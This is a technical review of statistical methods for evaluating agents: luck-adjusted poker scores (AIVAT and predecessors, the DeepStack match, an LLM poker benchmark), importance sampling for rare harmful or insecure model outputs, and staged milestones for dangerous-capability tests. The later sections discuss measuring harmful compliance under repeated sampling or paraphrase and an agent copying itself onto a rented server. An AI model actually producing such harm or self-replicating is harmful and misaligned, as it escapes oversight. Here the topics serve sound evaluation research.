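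The corrections would still average zero with a poor value function. Suppose the function put Alfred's value at only +3 after a harmless card and −1 after a 4. The expected value before the card would be 2.64, and the corrections would be −0.36 and +3.64, which again cancel over the 44 cards. The tester would remove less luck but introduce no bias. A function that treated good cards as bad would add noise, but the estimate would still be right on average. This depends on calculating the value before the card as the average of the values after it, using the true probabilities. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) write in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* that the estimate is optimal if the belief about the players is correct, and "at least unbiased" if it is wrong.

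Billings and Kan's own method, DIVAT (the ignorant value assessment tool), measures skill instead of subtracting luck. It compares each player's betting with a simple, honest baseline and adds up the expected gains and losses from each departure. A player's result is the sum of luck, skill and the value of the starting position, so both approaches estimate the same thing. On the hand where Alfred lost 11 small bets, his DIVAT score is a gain of about 1.2.

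DIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of 6.3 when a program played itself. In a 7,030-hand match between the program PsOpti1 and the expert Gautam Rao, the factor was 7.5. Duplicate dealing was not possible with a single human player. Rao won 0.048 small bets per hand, which DIVAT adjusted to 0.011. The adjusted standard error was still about 0.025, so the match did not show who was better.

DIVAT and duplicate dealing remove much of the same luck. Billings and Kan estimate that detecting PsOpti4's lead over PsOpti6 would take about 1,200 hands with DIVAT alone, 1,740 with duplicate dealing alone, and about 900 with both.

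DIVAT's hand-designed baseline applies only to two-player limit hold'em. White and Bowling (2009), in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, replaced it with a value function learned from records of earlier hands. Their method, MIVAT, chooses the function that gives the lowest variance on those records. They trained it on 450,000 hands and tested it on another 50,000. For a program playing limit hold'em against people, the standard deviation fell from 5.67 to 2.39, close to DIVAT's 2.24. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports that in no-limit hold'em MIVAT had reduced the standard deviation by 23%, which lowers the number of hands needed by only about 40%.

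### Averaging over hidden hands

Correcting for luck in the cards does not remove luck in the players' actions. Suppose agent A bluffs on the last betting round, agent B calls, and A loses 20 big blinds. B could not see A's cards, so B would have been just as likely to call the same bet if A had held a strong hand.

If the tester knows A's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each possible hand, the tester can work out how often A would have reached this point with other cards. Suppose that, weighted by these probabilities, 70% of A's possible hands beat B's and 30% lose. The average result is

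0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = +8

The tester records +8 instead of −20. Researchers call this technique imaginary observations. The tester doesn't need to know B's strategy, because the probability of B's actions is the same for every hand A might have held and so cancels out. The tester does need to see B's cards, even if B folded them, which is easy when the game runs on the tester's own server.

### Correcting for the agent's own choices

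A player's random choices, such as when to bluff, can be lucky or unlucky too. Suppose A's strategy in some situation is to bluff 30% of the time and check (decline to bet) 70% of the time. B happens to hold a strong hand, so the value function puts A at −6 after a bluff and −2 after a check. The expected value before the choice is

0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × (−2) = −3.2

If A bluffs, the correction is −3.2 − (−6) = +2.8. If A checks, it is −3.2 − (−2) = −1.2. A bluffs 30% of the time and checks 70% of the time, so the corrections again average zero. The tester treats A's choice as a random event with known probabilities, like drawing a card from a known deck.

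AIVAT combines all three steps:

AIVAT(z) = Σ p(z′) v(z′) / Σ p(z′) + Σ k_H

Here z is the finished hand, and z′ runs over every finished hand that matches it except for A's private cards. The payoff is v, and p is the probability of all the choices by the dealer and A that lead to a given situation, leaving out B's choices. The first term is the average over A's possible hands. The second adds a correction k_H for each point H at which the dealer or A made a choice:

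k_H = Σ_a Σ_h p(h·a) u(h·a) / Σ_h p(h) − Σ_h p(h·o) u(h·o) / Σ_h p(h·o)

Here, h runs over the situations at that point that differ only in A's private cards, h·a is the situation after choice a, o is the choice that occurred, and u is the value function. The first fraction is the expected value before the choice, and the second is the value after it.

The proof that k_H averages zero is short. Once play has reached H, the probability of choice o is

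Σ_h p(h·o) / Σ_h p(h)

because B's probabilities are the same for every h and cancel. Multiplying the second fraction in k_H by this probability leaves Σ_h p(h·o) u(h·o) / Σ_h p(h). Adding this up over all possible choices gives the first fraction, so the difference is zero on average for any fixed u. Burch and colleagues point out a practical benefit: players can't raise their expected score by changing their style to suit the method.

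### How much luck AIVAT removes

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on no-limit hold'em and on Leduc hold'em, a small research game with one private card per player and one shared card. Each Leduc test used 100,000 hands, and the no-limit results come from 1 million hands.

| Method | Leduc, program against itself | Leduc, mismatched opponent | No-limit hold'em, program against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
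| Chips won | 3.513 | 5.761 | 25.962 |
| MIVAT | 2.327 | 4.412 | 21.293 |
| MIVAT and imaginary observations | 1.928 | 4.295 | 16.073 |
| AIVAT, with the evaluated player's strategy | 0.006 | 1.437 | 8.095 |

*Standard deviation of the result of one hand.*

The first column is a best case because both players used a Nash equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average, and the value function came from that same strategy playing against itself. AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation even though it used only one player's strategy. An equilibrium strategy randomizes only between actions of equal expected value, so the other player's random choices hardly affected the estimate.

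In the second column, the opponent called or raised at random. The value function no longer matched the opponent's play, and the reduction fell to 75%. Using only the opponent's strategy gave 48%. Using both strategies gave 69%, less than using the evaluated player's alone, because each extra correction relies on the value function and can add noise if that function is poor. The estimates stayed accurate. The true expected win was 0.694 chips per hand, AIVAT estimated 0.691, and the chips won averaged 0.717.

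No-limit hold'em is too large to solve exactly, so Burch and colleagues took their value function from a much simplified version of the game that did not distinguish between most card situations. AIVAT still reduced the standard deviation by 69%, a variance ratio of 10. With the same value function, the ratio was also 10 against a much stronger program.

### The DeepStack match

In late 2016, DeepStack, a program by several of the same researchers, played heads-up no-limit hold'em against 33 professionals from 17 countries. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that the International Federation of Poker helped recruit them. Each player had four weeks to play 3,000 hands online, at up to four tables at once. The top three won prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. The organisers ranked the players by AIVAT so that nobody could win a prize just by getting good cards.

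The professionals played 44,852 hands, and 11 of them completed all 3,000. DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/hand in chips, and 486 ± 40 after the AIVAT adjustment, where both margins are for 95% confidence. Professionals regard 50 mbb/hand as a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. The unadjusted win was already significant, at more than four standard errors from zero. AIVAT had a larger effect on the results for individual players:

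| Player | Chips won by DeepStack | Luck-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Kaishi Sun | 5 ± 729 | 363 ± 116 |
| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |

*Results over 3,000 hands for five of the eleven finishers, in mbb/hand.*

Three of the 11 finishers were ahead of DeepStack in chips. In the luck-adjusted scores, DeepStack led all 11. Its lead was statistically significant against ten of them, up from four before the adjustment, while Sturc's result was still compatible with a tie. The ten results remain significant after Holm's correction, a standard way to account for testing several players at once.

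Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of 44. The published margins, 220 before adjustment and 40 after, imply a factor of about 30, the square of their ratio. If both margins were rounded to the nearest ten, the factor could be as high as 41. Among the 11 players who finished, it ranges from 21 to 47. A factor of 30 makes the 44,852 hands as informative as about 1.4 million unadjusted ones. The adjusted standard error was about 20 mbb/hand, half that of the Libratus match, from fewer than half as many hands.

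The margin of ± 40 covers luck in the hands that these 33 people played, but not luck in which professionals took part. If the 11 finishers were a random sample of professionals, the spread of their adjusted scores would give an average of 394 ± 230 mbb/hand. The 22 who stopped early lost about 740 mbb/hand on average, almost as much as they would have lost by folding every hand. Some may have stopped because they were losing, and AIVAT can't correct for that. DeepStack undoubtedly beat this group, but its average margin against professionals in general is much less certain.

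DeepStack also played 28 freezeout matches against people. In a freezeout, chips carry over from hand to hand until one player has them all. DeepStack won 14 matches, for a win rate of 0.5 ± 0.2. Burch and colleagues then applied AIVAT with a very simple value function, each player's share of the chips, and estimated DeepStack's chance of winning a match at 0.59 ± 0.018. Without AIVAT, that precision would take almost 3,000 matches. AIVAT reduces the required sample more for freezeouts than for single hands, probably because a freezeout contains many hands, and a plain win or loss discards nearly all the information in them.

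### Language models against a poker program

GTO Wizard, a poker training company, uses AIVAT to test language models. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), each model played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against the company's program, GTO Wizard AI, which approximates an equilibrium strategy. GTO Wizard AI had beaten Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100).

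The known strategy here is that of the opponent, GTO Wizard AI. AIVAT averages over the hands the opponent could have held and corrects for the opponent's random choices, so the tester does not need access to the language model's probabilities. This does not remove the luck in the language model's own choices.

| Model | Chips won | Luck-adjusted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
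| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |

*Results from March 2026, in bb/100. The standard errors are for the luck-adjusted results.*

Judged by its chips, GPT-5.4 beat one of the strongest poker programs in the world by 29 bb/100. The benchmark's three steps show why this is misleading. Averaging over the program's possible hands reduced the result to +5.5. GPT-5.4 had also received cards worth 9.6 and had gained 13.8 from the program's random choices, so its adjusted score was

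5.5 − 9.6 − 13.8 = −17.8 (after rounding)

A swing of this size is unsurprising over 5,000 hands. The unadjusted results of the DeepStack match imply a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand, which would give a standard error of 34 bb/100.

The first two models cannot be separated even after the adjustment. GPT-5.3's lead over GPT-5.4 is 1.8 bb/100, and the standard error of the difference is

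√(3.04² + 3.71²) = 4.8

The 95% interval for GPT-5.3's lead over GPT-5.4 runs from −7.6 to +11.2, so the lead is not significant. If the true lead were 1.8, detecting it with 80% power would take about 280,000 hands per model. The 5,000 hands cost $1,041 for GPT-5.3 and $1,915 for GPT-5.4, so the larger test would cost about $165,000. GPT-5.3's leads over the next three models are not significant either, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is.

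The benchmark's main results table makes such comparisons harder because it mixes two kinds of error bar. The ± value is one standard error for the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models and a 95% margin for all the others. A reader who compares GPT-5.3's −16 ± 3 with Claude Opus 4.6's −20.4 ± 8.6 would think the first score is almost three times as precise, but the standard errors in the appendix are 3.0 and 4.4.

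The evidence that these models lose to GTO Wizard AI is much stronger. Even GPT-5.3's 95% interval runs from −22 to −10 bb/100. But GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponent, so predictable play lowers a model's score only if the same choices would lose chips against an equilibrium strategy. Provost and colleagues think the models are highly exploitable, meaning that an opponent who studied them could win by more.

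### Giving uncertain hands less weight

A value function is usually more reliable in common situations than in rare ones. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation in the AIVAT*, calculate how uncertain the value function makes each hand's adjusted result, and give uncertain hands less weight. If x_t is the adjusted result of hand t, their estimate is

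Σ w_t x_t / Σ w_t, with w_t = 1 / Var(x_t)

where the variance is the part that comes from the value function's uncertainty.

They applied this to 10,000 published hands by Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. Weighting reduced the standard error from 99 to 75 mbb/hand, so the same precision needs 43.0% fewer hands. But the 99 is for their own unweighted estimate, which was noisier than the plain chip count, at 88. Compared with the chip count, weighting saves about 27% of hands. Knowing Pluribus's action probabilities reduced the error far more than weighting did. Its developers had used them to apply full AIVAT, which gave a standard error of 25.

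Weighting can also introduce bias. Suppose that the value function is least certain about hands with large pots, and that the agent wins most of its chips in those hands. Giving them less weight would then understate its win rate. For large samples, the bias is

Cov(w, x) / E[w]

which is zero only if the weights are uncorrelated with the adjusted results.

Kim and Sandholm estimate a bias of only 3 mbb/hand for their main model. They argue that its statistical assumptions make the weights independent of the results, and say the same of two other models they tried. Yet the estimated bias for those two was 80 mbb/hand, larger than the standard error of 74. The assumptions make a prediction's uncertainty depend only on the situation, but some situations are more profitable than others. A tester who uses this method should therefore also report the unweighted estimate, and treat a large gap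 between the weighted and unweighted estimates as a warning. Kim and Sandholm also show that someone who chooses the value function after seeing the results can produce almost any conclusion, so the tester must choose it beforehand.

### What the method needs

AIVAT can correct only for chance events whose probabilities are known. They are known for a shuffled deck, but not for a slow response or a changed page on a live website. An evaluator can solve this by simulating the environment and setting the probabilities. Suppose a simulated payment tool fails in 10% of runs, and a value function predicts a 40% chance of success after a tool failure and 70% otherwise. The expected chance of success is 67%, so the evaluator adds 27 points to the score of each run with a tool failure and subtracts 3 from each run without one. The correction can remove at most the share of run-to-run variance that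 such random events cause.

Differences between tasks are harder to correct for. In poker, each deal comes from a known distribution, so AIVAT can estimate how easy or hard a deal is and adjust for it. Software benchmarks rarely draw their tasks from a known distribution, and differences between tasks can account for most of the variance in coding agents' results.

AIVAT is fully effective only if it also has the action probabilities of the agent under test. If no player's probabilities are available, it reduces to MIVAT. A poker program calculates a probability for each action before choosing one. A language model often reasons at length before it acts, and many different lines of reasoning can end in the same tool call. The probability of that call is the sum of the probabilities of all those lines of reasoning. The sum has too many terms to calculate even with every token probability,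 and hosted models seldom provide those.

A tester could instead ask the model to choose again several times from the same point, and use the average value of those choices as the expected value. If the extra choices are independent and come from the same distribution, the correction still averages zero. But the extra calls cost money, and the tester needs a value function that can score an action before its result is known. For software tasks, the tester would probably have to train a predictor on earlier runs.

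Imaginary observations have no obvious counterpart in most software tasks, which have no opponent who acts without seeing the agent's private information. They could work in a negotiation if a tester wrote a program that draws its secret reserve price from a known distribution and makes each offer with a known probability, then had hosted models negotiate with it. The tester would know the program's probabilities and would not need the model's, as in the GTO Wizard Benchmark.

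## Importance sampling for rare behaviour

Luck-adjusted scores give more precise estimates of common results, but they help little with events that almost never happen. If an agent deletes a customer's data in one run out of 10,000, a tester who runs it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no deletions. Seeing none would show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. In importance sampling, the tester instead draws samples from a proposal distribution, in which the event happens often enough to count, and then weights each sample to correct for the change in distribution.

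### Reweighting the samples

Let p(y) be the probability that the tested model produces output y, and let Φ(y) be 1 if y contains the event and 0 if it does not. The probability of the event is

μ = Σ p(y) Φ(y)

Let q(y) be the probability of the same output under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × Φ(y)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from q, with each event counted at a weight of w(y) = p(y)/q(y). The tester therefore draws N outputs from q and calculates

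estimate = (1/N) Σ w(y_i) Φ(y_i)

If the proposal distribution q makes an output 1,000 times as likely as it is under the original distribution p, that output counts as a thousandth of an event. The estimate is unbiased provided that q can produce every event that p can.

The ideal proposal would produce only outputs that contain the event, in the same proportions as the tested model:

q*(y) = p(y) Φ(y) / μ

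Every weight would then equal μ, and a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown μ. But it shows that a good proposal should make the event common without changing the relative probabilities of the different ways it can happen.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express these two aims as two parts of the variance. Suppose that the event has probability r under the proposal. The average weight of an event must then be μ/r. Let χ² be the variance of the events' weights divided by the square of their average. The mean of w²Φ is r × (μ/r)² × (1 + χ²), and subtracting μ² gives the variance of one draw. Dividing by Nμ² gives the squared relative error of the estimate:

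(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The first part shrinks as the event becomes more common. The second is zero if every event has the same weight.

### A million samples or nine hundred

With plain sampling, the squared relative error is (1 − μ)/(Nμ). For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, reducing the relative error to 10% takes

N = 9,999 / 0.01 = 999,900

or about a million samples. If a proposal makes the event happen one time in ten with equal weights, the number is

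N = (0.9 / 0.1) / 0.01 = 900

The tester would expect 90 events, each with a weight of 0.001. Their total is 0.09, and dividing by 900 gives 1 in 10,000.

Uneven weights can eliminate this gain. With χ² = 10, the tester needs 10,900 samples instead of 900. With χ² = 999, the tester again needs a million, even though the event still happens in one sample out of ten.

Such a large χ² can arise easily. Suppose the event can happen by two routes, A and B, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The proposal makes route A happen in 10% of samples but makes route B ten times rarer, at 1 in 200,000. A sample that takes route A has a weight of 0.0005, and one that takes route B has a weight of 10. Getting a 10% relative error would take about 5 million samples, five times as many as plain sampling.

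The effective sample size is a common measure of how uneven the weights are. For the events in a sample, it equals

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

Ninety events with equal weights have an effective sample size of 90. If one event has 50 times the weight of each other event, the effective sample size falls to 7.5. The relative error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the effective sample size, so it rises from about 11% to 37%. In the extreme case, known as weight collapse, one or two samples determine almost the whole estimate.

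### Rare inputs

A tester can apply importance sampling to either the model's inputs or its outputs, and this choice affects what the estimated probability means. If the inputs vary, the probability is the share of inputs that cause the event. With a fixed input, it describes only the randomness in the model's outputs.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a given token would be a model's top choice for the next token when the input was random text. They did this for every combination of three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating the text. They chose tokens for which this probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

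Each method could call the model 2¹⁶ (65,536) times per estimate. With plain sampling, even the most common of these events would happen less than once on average in that many calls. Wu and Hilton obtained the reference probabilities from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. They chose both numbers in advance, so the ratio between them doesn't measure how many calls a method saves. The reference probabilities are also rough for the rarest tokens, because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would happen only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

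Two versions of importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favoured the target token, did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. But Wu and Hilton adjusted the methods' estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to other tokens with known probabilities. A tester could make the same adjustment only with a set of similar events with known probabilities.

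Importance sampling also depends on finding inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero, yet treating the codes as random immediately gives a good estimate.

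### Rare outputs for a fixed input

A chatbot that refuses a harmful request may still comply if a user asks often enough. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of the requests.

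To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used a less safe variant of each model as the proposal. A language model judged which responses were harmful, and they weighted each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. With 1,000 weighted samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. Across all their tests, which also covered flattery and invented facts, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

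The comparison with plain sampling can't verify the smallest estimates. If 10,000 samples contain one harmful response, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests for which plain sampling found no harmful response. One of their estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is far too small to check with 10,000 samples.

Even an accurate estimate of the probability of harm applies only to the exact wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make the paraphrases more likely to cause harm. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of harm was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the original and 0.19 for the riskiest paraphrase.

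To cover many wordings, they estimated how risk varies across requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

An estimate of F from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases predicted the worst cases among the rest fairly accurately. This was an easier test than predicting the risk of new requests, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups.

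Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could calculate precisely, which allowed a much stricter check. In their main tests, the event was that a given token, often a whole word, appeared somewhere in an output of up to 50 tokens. They added up the token's probability at each step until its first appearance, rather than just recording whether it appeared. This replaces a random result with its expected value, as averaging over private poker hands does. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave reference values with a relative error below 1%, even for the rarest events, whose probabilities were near 10⁻⁹.

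The proposal was again an altered copy of the model. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs, about 1,100 samples were enough for 95% of the estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million samples for the same accuracy, and about 950 times as much computing time, even counting the time spent creating the proposal.

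The savings were much smaller when the event required three given words. If the words had to appear in order, importance sampling used 35 times less computing time than simple sampling for an event with a probability of about 1 in 800,000. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 390, it used 59 times more, because creating the proposal took far more computing time than simply sampling. If the words could appear in any order, the best saving was a factor of 11. That event can happen in more ways, so its weights are harder to keep even.

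In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly edit a model's outputs at random, rather than altering the model, and favour edits that move a score, such as reading difficulty, towards rare values. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their single-token events, it found none with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

### Failure-prone regions of a benchmark

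Importance sampling can also measure how often a model fails on tasks it nearly always gets right. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, turned school maths problems into templates in which the names and numbers vary, each with about 100,000 versions. They found that failures were concentrated in a few versions. In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue.

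Their method starts with random versions and records which values appear in the failures. It then draws those values more often, repeats the process several times, and uses the final distribution as the proposal. Kim and colleagues mix in some of the original distribution to bound the weights. If a share λ of the samples comes from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 1/λ, and the estimate needs at most about 1/λ times as many samples as plain sampling.

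For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 83 to 156 times fewer samples than plain sampling, depending on λ. In all other cases it needed at most about 17 times fewer, and in some it saved no samples. These numbers are for the best settings, which the researchers found by comparing many runs. They counted only settings whose 99% intervals contained the reference value in 98% to 100% of repeated trials. The reference value was calculated from a billion draws resampled from stored answers. A tester with a new model would not know in advance which settings would meet this standard.

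The event was a wrong majority vote among several answers rather than a single wrong answer. The saving of up to 156 was for votes of 16 answers. With votes of four answers, the method needed at most about 21% fewer samples for the same model and template. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the problems the model consistently gets wrong, which makes failures easier to target but changes the estimand. Kim and colleagues also count each vote as one sample, although a vote of 16 takes 16 answers.

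"Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or a failure rate of 0.001%. The quoted failure rates range from 0.0254% to 2.59%. Where a million samples contained no failures, the result was only an upper limit of about 0.0005% on the failure rate.

### When the proposal misses a route

The greatest danger is an estimate that is far too low but has a small error bar. In the example with routes A and B, a sample of 900 would usually contain about 90 events by route A and none by route B. The estimate would be about 1 in 20,000, half the true value. All the observed weights would be equal, so the effective sample size would be 90 and the reported relative error only about 10%.

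Importance sampling is still unbiased here, because over many experiments the rare overestimates balance the frequent underestimates. About one such experiment in 220 would contain an event by route B, and that event's weight of 10 would make the estimate more than 100 times too high. A tester who runs only one experiment will almost certainly get an underestimate.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. The paper estimates how often versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code still wrote insecure code, using samples from a less safe variant. Its main estimate assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly from the less safe variant to the tested model, and uses the sampled failures to estimate the slope. Importance sampling on the same outputs serves only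 as a cross-check.

Both estimates were compared with direct counts, some of which took 100,000 outputs. Each estimate used 1,024 outputs checked for failures, plus a less demanding scan of unchecked outputs. Of 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. On single-line code completions, where each failure had one typical form, importance sampling was about as accurate as extrapolation. On whole functions, which could fail in several ways, its accuracy depended on whether the less safe variant produced the same failures as the tested model.

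| Failures that the proposal also produced | Directly counted rate | Importance sampling estimate ÷ direct count | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 11 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 61% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 4.56 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 97% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.08 | 1.88 |
| 100% | 7.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.94 | 1.21 |

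*Seven of the twelve tests on whole functions. The first column gives the share of directly counted failures whose program also appeared among the proposal's failures. A ratio of 1 is a perfect match.*

In the first row, importance sampling gave about one eightieth of the directly counted rate. The 95% interval for the ratio was fairly narrow, from 0.0082 to 0.02, but well below the correct value of 1. In the second row, a single rare failure with a large weight made the estimate 11 times too high, though the wide interval, from 0.19 to 52, was a visible warning.

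The second and third rows come from a task in which the program had to load a file safely. Fine-tuning had taught the model to use a safe loading function. In all the failures in the direct counts, the program used that function but did not catch an error it raises on a malicious file. A proposal that mainly makes the *unsafe* function more common would miss these failures.

Making the event more common in the sample can make the estimate worse. In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues moved the proposal further towards failure. The typical error remained small, but one estimate became 283 times too low. A single output had supplied 99.1% of that estimate under a slightly milder proposal, and the stronger proposal didn't produce that output in 1,024 attempts.

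### Checking an estimate

No calculation on the samples alone can rule out a missed route, but several checks can expose one:

- **Effective sample size.** The tester should report it for the events, along with the share of the estimate that comes from the largest weight. A low effective sample size shows that the estimate is unreliable, but a high one doesn't show that the proposal covers every route.
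- **Average weight.** Over all samples, including those without the event, the weights should average 1. A much lower average suggests that the proposal neglects part of the original distribution. However, this check would not detect a missed route with a probability of 1 in 20,000, because its effect on the average is too small.
- **Several proposals.** Different proposals may favour different routes. Dorman and colleagues explain how to combine them by dividing p(y) by the weighted average of their probabilities. An event then gets an extreme weight only if all the proposals make it too rare.
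- **A second method.** In the first row of the table, the two estimates differ by a factor of 100, which is a clear warning. In the third row they differ by only a factor of three, yet both are much too low.
- **Ordinary runs.** The estimate should be consistent with a sample from the original model. In the first row, it implied about 0.3 failures in the direct count, which found 21.
- **Causes of failure.** The tester should sort the sampled events by cause and compare them with failures from ordinary runs and past incidents. A known cause that never appears suggests a missed route.

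Squared relative error can make a method that usually misses the event look accurate in a modest number of trials. Yang and colleagues point out that an estimate of zero has a squared relative error of only 1, while one that is ten times too high has a squared relative error of 81. In one of their tests, the event with the worst estimates appeared to show the greatest improvement over plain sampling by this measure. They instead measure how many powers of ten separate each estimate from the truth, and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

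### How far the method reaches agents

None of these studies tests full agent tasks. Their events occur in short texts, single chat responses, maths answers and short programs. Agents often produce thousands of tokens, and the weight of a run is a product with one factor for each token:

w = Π p(token | text so far) / q(token | text so far)

Suppose that, among runs where the event occurs, each token multiplies the weight by an independent factor whose standard deviation is 10% of its mean. After L tokens, 1 + χ² equals 1.01^L, which is 1.6 for 50 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. The number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to 1 + χ². A well-designed proposal can avoid some of this growth. Yang and colleagues still found large savings at 50 tokens, but an agent's run can be hundreds of times longer.

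An agent's environment does not affect the weight if it responds to the same actions with the same probabilities under both models, because those probabilities appear in both p and q and cancel. Angell and colleagues use this cancellation to extend their formula to conversations with a simulated user. They also extend the formula to models that reason before answering, but they tested neither extension. For a reasoning model, the weight must include every token of the reasoning, which can be much longer than the answer.

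Altering the model's outputs in this way also requires token probabilities from both the tested model and the proposal, which outside testers of hosted models can rarely get. Weighted ensemble sampling doesn't need these probabilities because it copies promising runs instead of altering the model's outputs.

Changing the inputs is more practical for outside testers because they choose the input probabilities. Kim and colleagues' method needs only the model's answers. A tester could apply the same idea to the random events in an agent's simulated environment. Suppose an agent makes two calls to a payment tool, each call independently fails 1% of the time, and the agent charges the customer twice in 20% of runs where both calls fail. Double charges happen in 1 run out of 50,000, and measuring that rate to within 10% takes about 5 million runs without importance sampling.

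If the tester raises the tool's failure rate to 50%, double charges happen in 5% of runs, each with a weight of (0.01/0.5)², or 0.0004. The same precision then takes 1,900 runs. The weights remain manageable because the tester has changed the probabilities of only two random events, however many tokens the agent writes. The method works only if the tester knows which events matter and how often they happen in real use. If the agent also double-charges customers for a reason unrelated to tool failures, raising the failure rate will not make those cases easier to find.

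## Splitting long tasks into stages

Rare successes are as hard to measure as rare failures. Suppose an agent completes a long and dangerous task, such as installing a copy of itself on a rented server, once in 1,000 runs. In 100 runs it will probably score zero, just like an agent that never succeeds. But the agent may complete some parts of the task fairly often, and a tester can measure those parts separately.

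### Multiplying success rates

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this for dangerous-capability tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in a fixed order. The tester starts several runs at the beginning of each stage, as if the agent had already completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

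P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(M_n given M_(n−1))

where M_i means passing milestone i, the end of stage i.

Suppose that a task has three stages, each with a 10% success rate, and the tester can afford 300 runs. With 300 whole runs, the squared relative error is

(1 − 0.001) / (300 × 0.001) = 3.33

which gives a relative error of about 180%. There is also a 74% chance of seeing no success at all. With 100 runs per stage, the squared relative errors of the three rates approximately add:

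3 × (1 − 0.1) / (100 × 0.1) = 0.27

The relative error is about 52%, or 54% without the approximation. Using stages therefore reduces the variance by a factor of more than 11. Staged runs and whole runs require a similar amount of testing if the tester can stop a whole run as soon as it fails a stage, because the average whole run then covers only 1.11 stages.

More stages soon stop helping. For the same task and 300 runs, two equally hard stages would give a relative error of about 64%, and four or five would give about 50%. Stages can even increase the variance when success is common. With two equally hard stages and a fixed number of runs, the method helps only if each stage has a success rate below about one third. (Stage runs are shorter, so the method can still save money above that level.)

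### Why the estimates are too low

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) tested the method on ten tasks with two to eight stages each. The agents used GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5 for some easier tasks. For each task, the researchers ran every stage 100 times, starting each later stage from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous stage. They then compared the result with 100 runs of the whole task.

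When a whole run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every correct intermediate answer in order, the whole-run success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, the milestone estimate was below the whole-run rate on all ten tasks, and the whole-run rate fell outside the interval on seven.

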